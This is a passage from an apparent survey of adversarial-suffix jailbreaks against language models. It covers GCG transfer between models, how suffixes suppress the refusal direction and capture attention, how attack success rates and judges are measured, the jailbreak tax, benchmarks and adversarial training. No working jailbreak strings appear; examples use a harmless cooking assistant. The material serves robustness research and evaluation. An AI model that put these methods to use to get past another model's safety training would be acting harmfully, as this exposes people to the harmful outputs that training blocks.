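The last row, which people usually quote, doesn't describe a universal input, because the attacker could try four suffixes on each request. The best single suffix against GPT-4 worked on about a third of requests. The scoring for PaLM-2 was also lenient, since Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

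Adding Guanaco to the training models raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes raised success a lot on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often could not interpret the longer input and replied with a request for clarification.

The success rate on GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so a suffix optimised on Vicuna was in effect optimised on a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attacking those.

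### Two puzzles

On Llama-2, the shared suffix succeeded on 88% of its training requests, compared with only 56% when GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request. One would expect the opposite, because optimising a suffix for one request is an easier task than optimising it for many.

One possible reason is that a suffix can lower the loss on a single request in ways that don't lead to an answer, and fewer of these ways work on 25 requests at once. Another is that adding requests gradually gives the search a good starting point for each new one. The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues also did better on Llama-2 when it started from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. Zou and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

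The advantage also disappears in other experiments. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists results on HarmBench's requests, and individual suffixes beat shared ones on every model with figures for both. Their success rate was 34.5% against 20.0% for shared suffixes on Llama-2 7B, and 36.0% against 5.5% on Llama-2 70B. These tests used different requests, a different judge and Llama-2's default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. That prompt can greatly lower an attack's success rate. When Arditi and colleagues jailbroke Llama-2 7B by editing its weights, they succeeded on 22.6% of requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it.

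An attacker may be able to make a suffix that works on many requests by optimising it for just one. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each for one request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of these, and the best on between 20% and 60%. They also compared ten suffixes, each made for a different request, with one suffix made for all ten requests using about the same total computation. In three repeats, at least one of the ten was more universal than the shared suffix every time on Qwen2.5-1.5B, twice on Llama-3.1-8B and never on Gemma2-2B.

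When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, its success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, even though the loss was still falling slowly. They suspected overfitting, meaning that the suffix had come to depend on quirks of those four models.

*Breadth Beats Depth* offers some indirect evidence about whether long searches overfit to the source model. Its BOSS method runs no suffix for more than 80 steps. With suffixes optimized on Llama-2, BOSS raised GCG's average success on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. Success on Llama-2 itself rose even more, which overfitting alone would not explain, because a long search that overfits to Llama-2 should do better on that model. The way BOSS picks its final suffix seems to matter more than the length of the search. Using BOSS's ranking only for that final choice already brought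 average transfer to 66.6%.

### How well suffixes have transferred since

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Models whose safety training used preference optimisation, which relies on comparisons between better and worse replies, were extremely hard to jailbreak. Models that had only learned to imitate example replies were much less robust.

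The HarmBench results fit this pattern. Arditi and colleagues put Llama-2 in the preference-optimised group and the Qwen chat models in the other, and a shared suffix succeeded on 20.0% of requests against Llama-2 7B and 73.3% against Qwen 7B. But Zou and colleagues reported 84% success against Llama-2, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that preference-optimised models resist these attacks.

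Transfer is just as uneven in more recent tests. The table shows how well suffixes that *Breadth Beats Depth* optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on that model and on the seven others.

| Model | GCG | GCG with BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (source) | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 72.2% | 86.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 49.8% | 82.2% |
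| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 5.8% | 7.2% |

The plain GCG suffixes worked better on Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2 than on the model they were made for. A high transfer rate can therefore be due more to the other model's weakness than to the suffix. Every prompt also told the model to begin with the target opening, which may explain some of the success.

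Ball and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between two small models. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used text alone to attack 16 models that accept both images and text. They optimised each suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. It tended to do better on models built from the same language model as the two it was optimised on, while sharing an image component made little difference.

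### Shared inputs and similar models

Gupta and colleagues also studied why transfer is possible. Two networks can give the same output for every input but represent information differently inside, as if one had rotated the other's internal coordinates. Any change to the input then changes both outputs equally. A change δ to the first network's internal activations adds w · δ to its output, where w is the set of weights that turns activations into the output. In the second network, the same δ adds w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation.

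If the rotation is random, the change is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The effect also shrinks as the number of internal dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions, its average size is about 1% of the effect on the original network.

Soft prompts are sequences of embeddings that don't have to match real tokens. In tests, soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly failed on others, even when the embeddings had the same length. GCG's suffixes avoid this problem because they are ordinary text, which every model can take as input. This explains why a suffix can transfer, but it doesn't predict which suffixes will, because real models don't compute identical functions.

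Some suffixes may transfer between models because they have a readable meaning. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of theirs contained a fairly readable instruction to restate the first sentence with "Sure", which other models could presumably follow. They had the impression that such phrases were more common when they optimised over several requests and models. An early study of GPT-2, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), found that the model represented nonsense triggers much as it represented the text they were meant to produce. The study left transfer between models as an open problem.

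*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) examines similarity between whole models. Angell, Brinkmann and He applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 requests, gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model. They measured a prompt's strength on one model as the average score a judge gave its ten replies. They counted the prompt as a success on another model if at least one of the ten replies there scored 0.5 or higher.

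To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. They rated the models as more similar the more the two sets of neighbours overlapped. A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other well whenever the two models were very similar. For less similar models, it sometimes predicted success well and sometimes poorly.

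To better test cause and effect, Angell and colleagues then made models more similar. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher's replies to harmless instructions, while keeping the student's own refusals of harmful ones. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

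Most of these jailbreaks were not optimised suffixes, but Angell and colleagues also ran GCG on the students. The resulting suffixes transferred better to the teachers than suffixes optimised on the same models before the training. This supports the idea that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies helped the 2023 attack. It doesn't prove that similar representations are the cause, because a student also learns to write like its teacher, and GCG's targets in this experiment were replies written by the student.

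### Suppressing refusal

Other explanations start from what a suffix does inside a model. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless instructions. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The result is a direction in the model's activations:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

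Removing this direction from a model's activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a request for three benefits of yoga. The researchers call it the refusal direction, though they acknowledge it might represent something else, such as danger.

They then examined one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 requests that the model normally refused. The refusal direction was strongly active for these requests and stayed so when they added random tokens. When they added the adversarial suffix instead, its activity dropped to about the level seen for harmless requests. Earlier work had reported that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if a model represents "this is harmful" separately from "I should refuse", and a suffix mainly affects the second.

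One suffix on one small model is thin evidence, and Ball and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, on each of four models, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They measured how far a suffix pushed the activations away from refusal:

push = (activation without suffix) · r − (activation with suffix) · r

If the pancake request scores 5 along the refusal direction and the suffix lowers this to 1, the push is 4. Suffixes with a larger push worked on more requests, and requests that initially scored lower were easier to jailbreak. Changes in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied by model. When Ball and colleagues used these findings to modify existing attacks, the attacks succeeded more often, so the relationship doesn't seem to be a coincidence.

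The similarity between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on different ones. These results would make sense if suffixes mostly weaken refusal in general rather than for a specific request.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds evidence using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. Some tokens in a suffix strongly suppressed features linked to refusal. For the tokens that suppressed them most, also switching off the model's harm-related features made little further difference. The study took its suffixes from another project because GCG didn't work on either of its two models.

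### Capturing attention

Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Arditi and colleagues studied how one suffix affected the parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction. These parts normally attended to the harmful request, but with the suffix present, they attended to the suffix instead.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this idea by blocking attention from the suffix to different parts of the text in 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B. Blocking the route to the template tokens just before the reply made the jailbreak fail almost every time, while blocking other routes only sometimes did. This block still stopped most attacks when the researchers had already written an affirmative opening for the model, so the suffix does more than produce "Sure". They also copied the attention output at those template tokens from successful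 attacks into failed ones, and most of the failures became successes.

They measured how much the suffix dominates the last template token. Let Y be the total attention output at that token and Yₛ the part that comes from the suffix:

dominance = (Yₛ · Y) / (Y · Y)

If the request contributes (1, 0), the suffix (3, 0) and everything else nothing, the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75. GCG's suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other kinds, including hand-written jailbreaks. More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in the layer used for most comparisons. The correlation persisted among only the attempts that the model had refused, so dominance is not just a side effect of success.

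If dominance helps a suffix work, increasing it should make suffixes more universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix. For suffixes optimised on a single request, average success across all requests rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1 and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5.

They also tried the reverse, reducing the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. The attacks' success rate fell from about 60% to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama-3.1. The models' scores on ordinary tasks dropped by at most 2.2 percentage points. The searches that produced these suffixes didn't take the defence into account.

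The attention and refusal explanations are compatible, since a model that gives little weight to the harmful request is less likely to refuse it. But the attention experiments concern universality across requests, and most of them used one small model. They don't show whether a suffix that captures attention in one model will do so in another.

### What transfer can and cannot show

If a suffix worked reliably on models that different companies had trained independently, the models would probably share a weakness, perhaps because their training text or safety training was similar. Fixing one model would leave the others exposed. Success on closely related models, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, is weaker evidence of a widespread weakness because they may have inherited the same fault.

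Universality affects how failures should be counted. When one suffix works on 84 of 100 requests, the 84 harmful replies may reflect a single fault in how the model decides to refuse. The search doesn't identify that fault. Ben-Tov and colleagues needed both GCG's suffixes and interventions in the model to trace it.

We learn much less from a failed transfer, because the suffix may simply have been a poor one for that model. Gemma-7B is less robust than it looks in the table above, where suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on at most 7.2% of requests. I-GCG with BOSS, also starting from Llama-2, reached 26.8%. When Geisler and colleagues ran GCG directly on Gemma 1.1 7B, a closely related version, it succeeded on 63%.

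An attack may also fail because a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model. Zou and colleagues suspected that this was happening to some of their requests in Claude's chat interface. When they started the conversation with a word game that replaced key terms in the request, they got a harmful reply from Claude 2, on which their suffixes had almost never worked.

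## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Published success rates for GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat range from 2% to more than 60%. The studies differ in their requests and search budgets, and also in how they count successes.

### What goes into a success rate

Mazeika and colleagues give a formal definition in HarmBench. Suppose an attack has produced inputs x₁, …, x_N for a harmful behaviour y. The attack success rate is then:

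ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here f_T(xᵢ) is the model's reply to input xᵢ, cut off after T tokens. The judge c returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over every behaviour in a test set gives the percentage that papers report, which depends on:

- the requests in the test set
- the number of attempts at each request, and whether one success is enough
- the decoding method, which can be greedy (always taking the likeliest next token, so that an input always gets the same reply) or can pick tokens partly at random
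- the length of the reply
- the judge
- the threshold, if the judge gives a grade. A vague paragraph about batter might score 6 out of 10 as an answer to the pancake request, which is a success with a threshold of 5 and a failure with a threshold of 10.

HarmBench uses greedy decoding and a reply length of 512 tokens. Earlier papers had no standard length, and Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length could shift success rates by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) suspect that the judge causes these shifts, because adding text to the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless.

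HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, and 110 of them involve an image. The other 400 consist of 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 requests that come with background material. Mazeika and colleagues included this last group partly because many standard requests ask for things already online. One of them searched Google and found answers to half of 20 AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 requests with background material. They also removed or changed requests that people often make for good reasons.

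Other test sets were built less carefully. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had treated as harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and some only asked whether the model could do something. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. In the earlier comparison, models had "failed" on 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak.

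### One attempt or a hundred

The formula given earlier for diffusion inpainting applies to any attack that makes repeated, independent attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. An attacker who can recognise a success and try again may care most about the higher figures, but all three describe the same attack on the same model.

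The average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to work out the success rate over many attempts. Suppose one model has a 1% chance, on each attempt, of answering any of 100 forbidden requests, while another always answers one of them and never answers the rest. Both average 1% on a single attempt. After 100 attempts per request, the first model will have answered about 63 requests and the second only one.

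Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 decoding settings. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, but it also gave a small chance to some requests that had almost none, and 49 attempts were often enough for one of them to succeed.

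In a comparison published in 2023, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% against Llama 2 13B and GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG was judged on only one reply, generated with the last suffix from its search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the suffixes GCG produced during its search.

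They also tested repetition alone by sending the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. At least one of 50 attempts succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, with a slightly different judge, and most had scored below 60%. The 83% is probably inflated, because Chouldechova and colleagues had criticised these same requests as often harmless. Even so, a jailbreak that gets many attempts needs to beat plain requests repeated the same number of times.

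### Different quantities under one name

Even a fixed set of replies can produce several success rates. In this invented example, an attacker tries three suffixes on four requests to the cooking assistant:

| Suffix | Pancakes | Omelettes | Waffles | Porridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| B | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| C | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |

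Five of the 12 attempts succeeded, which is 42%. The best single suffix worked on 50% of the requests, and at least one suffix worked on 75%. Researchers could report any of these as the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues list six such quantities, which also differ in whether the attacker developed the inputs on the test requests or on separate ones. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the best single input, while others use it for any success among several.

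They argue that a success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that two rates are comparable only if two conditions hold. First, the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing success in one attempt with success in 392 attempts fails this condition, as would a medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients it had. Second, each rate must accurately measure its probability, which requires suitable requests and a reliable judge. Using the same set-up for every model doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model than on another.

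The argument applies only to comparisons. One confirmed harmful reply still proves that the model can produce it, whatever the success rate.

### What different judges count

The simplest judge searches a reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. It is fast and takes little compute, but it accepts gibberish, jokes and answers to the wrong question. It also rejects a reply that apologises and then gives the requested instructions.

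In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) reran GCG and judged the replies both by phrase matching and by asking GPT-4o whether they were harmful. They ran each attack ten times, on AdvBench and on a set of harmful coding requests.

| Model | Requests | Phrase matching | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
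| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | Not used | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | Not used | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, phrase matching raised the measured attack success rate by about 30 percentage points for both small models. It was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the standard refusal phrases. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but the three models they tested come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

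The choice of judge can also make a new attack look like an improvement. Tan and colleagues tested a more random version of GCG on Llama-3.2-1B. Under phrase matching, it scored 73.6% on AdvBench, up from 68.7% for the original GCG, but there was no clear difference when GPT-4o was the judge.

HarmBench judges most replies with a classifier that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. They tested judges on three kinds of reply that often cause mistakes, and many earlier judges did badly on them: refusals that turn into compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. For copyrighted text, HarmBench instead uses a program that checks whether the reply contains the protected passage.

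The HarmBench classifier counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success, even if the result is wrong. If someone asks for a malicious program and the model writes one that doesn't run, the attack still counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate safety from ability, since otherwise a model could look safe just because it was incompetent.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) graded how useful a reply would be to someone who wanted to cause harm. Their judge considers whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply is. They found that existing judges greatly overstated success compared with human ratings, and that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable.

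*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a reference answer. Its judge, FJAR, compares each reply with a list of points that a real answer would need to cover, then labels the reply as a refusal or as irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. For the pancake request, a recipe for toast would be irrelevant, "mix the ingredients and cook them" would be unhelpful, and a recipe that used salt instead of flour would be incorrect.

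They tested FJAR and other judges on replies to 200 AdvBench requests, using five attacks on each of four models. Five graduate students judged the same replies and settled disagreements by majority vote. The table shows average success rates over the 20 combinations of attack and model.

| Judge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 70% |
| GPT-4, rating harmfulness | 39% |
| HarmBench classifier | 36% |
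| StrongREJECT | 21% |
| People | 11% |
| FJAR | 10% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2% |

The largest gap between phrase matching and human judgment was for CodeChameleon on Vicuna-7B. Phrase matching gave it a 94% success rate, the highest of the five attacks on that model, while people gave it 2%, the lowest. The reference answers made a big difference to FJAR, which averaged 18.5% without them. Unhelpful replies were the most common kind of failure.

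The HarmBench classifier's figures differ from the students' partly because the students required a detailed and correct answer, whereas HarmBench accepts an attempt. The table also compares only totals, so a judge could match the students' overall figure while disagreeing with them about which replies succeeded. Six of the automated judges each have the same figure for PAIR on Vicuna as on GPT-4o-mini, which may be a copying mistake.

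Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. Reviewers without relevant training may not know whether dangerous instructions would work. People can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons. When nine reviewers judged 40 replies for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, their agreement was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it treated harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave useful help.

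### How a judge's mistakes change the result

If a judge's error rates are known, it is easy to calculate their effect. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The rate it reports will, on average, be:

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

False successes matter most when real ones are rare. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge labels 90% of successes and 5% of failures as successful, the reported rate will be about 5.9%, and most of the attempts it counts will be failures.

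Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it labels 76% and 16% as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

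Such differences occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 often gave an unusual kind of safe reply that their judges mistook for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In another test, their rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge scored the same attack at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, reversing the order. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

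### Getting an answer and getting a good one

Measuring how much a jailbreak damages a dangerous answer is hard, because few people can check the answer and there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare it with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used an instruction or further training to make Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about biology or maths. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's safety training would make it refuse. They then ran eight attacks and marked the answers.

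They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost, counting only the questions it answers:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Suppose a cooking assistant normally gets 90% of its recipes right. If a jailbreak makes it answer nearly every forbidden question but only 45% of the recipes are right, the attack has a success rate near 100% and a jailbreak tax (the relative loss in accuracy) of 50%.

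The tax varied widely between attacks. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths by about 91%, from 94% to roughly 8%, while some other attacks barely reduced it. The model therefore still had its abilities after learning to refuse, and the jailbreaks caused the loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to its tax. The tax was no lower for larger versions of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters, and harder maths problems didn't consistently raise it.

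*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, from Anthropic, reports the more worrying finding that jailbroken models can keep most of their accuracy. Anthropic tested the paper's 28 jailbreaks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost 7.7%. On four of the five sets, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak.

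The results conflict less than the headline figures suggest, because 91% is the loss from the most damaging attack in one study, while 7.7% is the average loss across 28 attacks in the other. Both studies found some attacks that caused almost no loss. In the Anthropic study, these included GCG, whose suffixes caused little loss on Haiku 4.5 and almost none on any model after it.

The attacks also differ in how they change the question. PAIR has another model rewrite it, which can drop a number or change the meaning so that even a perfect model would get the original problem wrong. The Anthropic study used fixed templates that keep the question's content, although some disguise it. Stronger models were better at understanding the disguised questions, which explains much of their advantage. That skill doesn't help when a rewrite has lost information needed for the answer, which may be why larger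 Llama models did no better.

The Anthropic study tried ten ways of asking for an answer with each jailbreak and kept the best result. A determined attacker might do the same, but choosing the best of ten on the test questions makes the loss look smaller. Multiple-choice questions also limit the possible loss. With four options, a model that normally scores 80% can still score about 25% by guessing, which is a tax of 69%.

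Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over the Claude models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%, so the loss on complicated projects may not be as small as on exam questions. The study tested only Claude models, and most of its jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters.

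### Separating ordinary safety from resistance to attack

A model that often answers harmful requests without any attack will also have a high attack success rate. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026 by an industry and research consortium, separates the two by sending each request both plainly and inside a jailbreak. It calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

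The benchmark uses 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and tested eight open-weight models. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The hazards that models handled best without an attack often had the largest gaps:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
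| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Compared with plain requests, jailbreaks made models much less safe on violent crimes and slightly safer on sexual content. This difference is not visible in the rates under attack alone, which are about the same for both categories.

Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they were rated safer under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the altered requests, or given disguised replies that the judge misread. The benchmark can't yet distinguish between these explanations.

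Its definition of an unsafe reply is also broader than StrongREJECT's. For most hazards, a reply is unsafe if it gives specific help with the harmful act or treats the act as acceptable, so a reply that endorses a crime counts even if it contains no usable detail.

The judge, a group of language models, is a serious weakness. On a set of human-labelled replies to jailbreaks, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report at least 37.9% of all replies as unsafe for any model, and the measured rates were 11% and 19%. The labelled replies must therefore differ from the rest, so the error rates can't be used to correct the results. MLCommons grades models relative to a reference model to cancel out shared errors, but this doesn't help if the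 judge makes more mistakes on some models than on others.

MLCommons first tried about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 models. It kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models, then favoured the ones that most models had handled safely. This leaves room for a jailbreak to increase unsafe replies. But because the requests aren't a random sample of each hazard, neither rate estimates how often a model is unsafe in ordinary use.

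The benchmark takes its hazards and techniques from fixed lists, so it has no requests that test harms outside its 11 categories. It covers only single text messages, which leaves out long conversations, images and agents that use tools. Its 12 attacks all come from existing work, and the published results cover only 11 of them because the judge couldn't handle the other one.

MLCommons also tries to exclude any model that it used to develop the attacks, so that no model is tested on prompts tuned against it. One of the eight was included anyway, so its gap may be overstated. The rule makes the comparison between models fairer, but it means that the benchmark mostly measures resistance to prepared attacks and doesn't measure resistance to a search like GCG or PAIR that adapts to the target model's responses.

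## What success and failure say about robustness

A successful attack proves that a model can produce the forbidden output, provided the judge labeled the output correctly. A failed attack proves much less, because another allowed input might have worked. An attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of requests an attacker could get the model to answer.

### A lower bound

Let A be the set of inputs that the threat model allows. Let J(x, g) be 1 if the judge decides that the model's reply to input x fulfils the goal g, and 0 otherwise. For N goals, the share that some allowed input can break is:

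V = (1/N) · Σ_g max J(x, g), with the maximum taken over every x in A

An attack with a limited budget tries some of these inputs and submits one, x_g, for each goal. Its result can't be higher than the maximum, so:

(1/N) · Σ_g J(x_g, g) ≤ V

The left side is the attack success rate. Suppose GCG gets the cooking assistant to answer 40 of 100 forbidden requests and PAIR gets it to answer 30, with 20 requests in common. Together they succeed on 50 requests, so V is at least 50%. A third attack could raise this minimum but not lower it. Finding V exactly would require testing every allowed input, which is impossible even for short suffixes.

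The inequality can fail if the judge wrongly counts refusals as successes, because the measured rate can then be higher than V. It also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. When the software picks tokens partly at random, it is hard to show that even one input is safe. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) keep the prompt fixed and search the model's possible replies for a harmful one that is likely enough to matter. If the software chooses each token from the ten most likely, there are 10²⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens. Finding a harmful reply shows that the prompt is unsafe, but a failed search rules out only the replies it examined.

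Statistics can put an upper limit on the success rate of a particular attack. Suppose an attack fails on all 100 requests in a random sample from a large collection. If its true success rate on the collection is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. The rate is therefore probably below about 3%. For n requests without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n.

This limit applies only to the attack that was run, with the same budget and settings. It isn't a limit on V, because a stronger attack could succeed on all of the same 100 requests.

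### Testing an attack on problems with known solutions

When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. Carlini and colleagues separated these explanations in 2023 by testing attacks on problems known to have a solution. Failure on such a problem can't be due to the model's robustness, so the attack must have been too weak to find the solution.

They used GPT-2 to build each problem from a known solution. They took a short piece of text, such as "Barack", put many different token sequences in front of it and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. The model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but with "The first name [" in front, it would probably close the bracket instead. They chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million as the targets. The attacks then had to find the sequence that had produced the target, or another that worked.

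| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

ARCA was the stronger of the two attacks and still missed nearly 90% of the solutions, so its poor results against Vicuna are weak evidence that the model is robust.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked three models that accept images as well as text. By adjusting the image, they made every model, including a version trained with human feedback, produce the chosen toxic output every time. Safety training had not removed the behaviour. But an image can put a model into internal states that no text can reach, so this didn't prove that a text prompt would work. They conjectured that a better search method would find one that did, and GCG found such prompts the next month.

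An attack that passes such a test may still be too weak for harder problems. GPT-2 had no safety training, and the test could include only problems with solutions common enough for brute force to find. The random-token test in *Claudini* isn't limited to problems brute force can solve. Its input has room for the target and an instruction to repeat it, so a solution should exist even though random guessing would almost never find it.

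### Training against one attack

Developers can use a fixed-target attack to train a model as well as to test it. In adversarial training, a program searches for inputs that break the current model, trains the model to refuse them and then searches again. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GCG in a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). A full GCG run takes about 20 minutes per input on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 inputs and continues to improve them as the model changes. Each of its 500 rounds works as follows:

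1. It draws eight inputs from the pool and runs five GCG steps on each against the current model.
2. It adjusts the model to make the target string t less likely and a fixed refusal r more likely, using the loss −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x).
3. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations in the same update, so that it stays useful.

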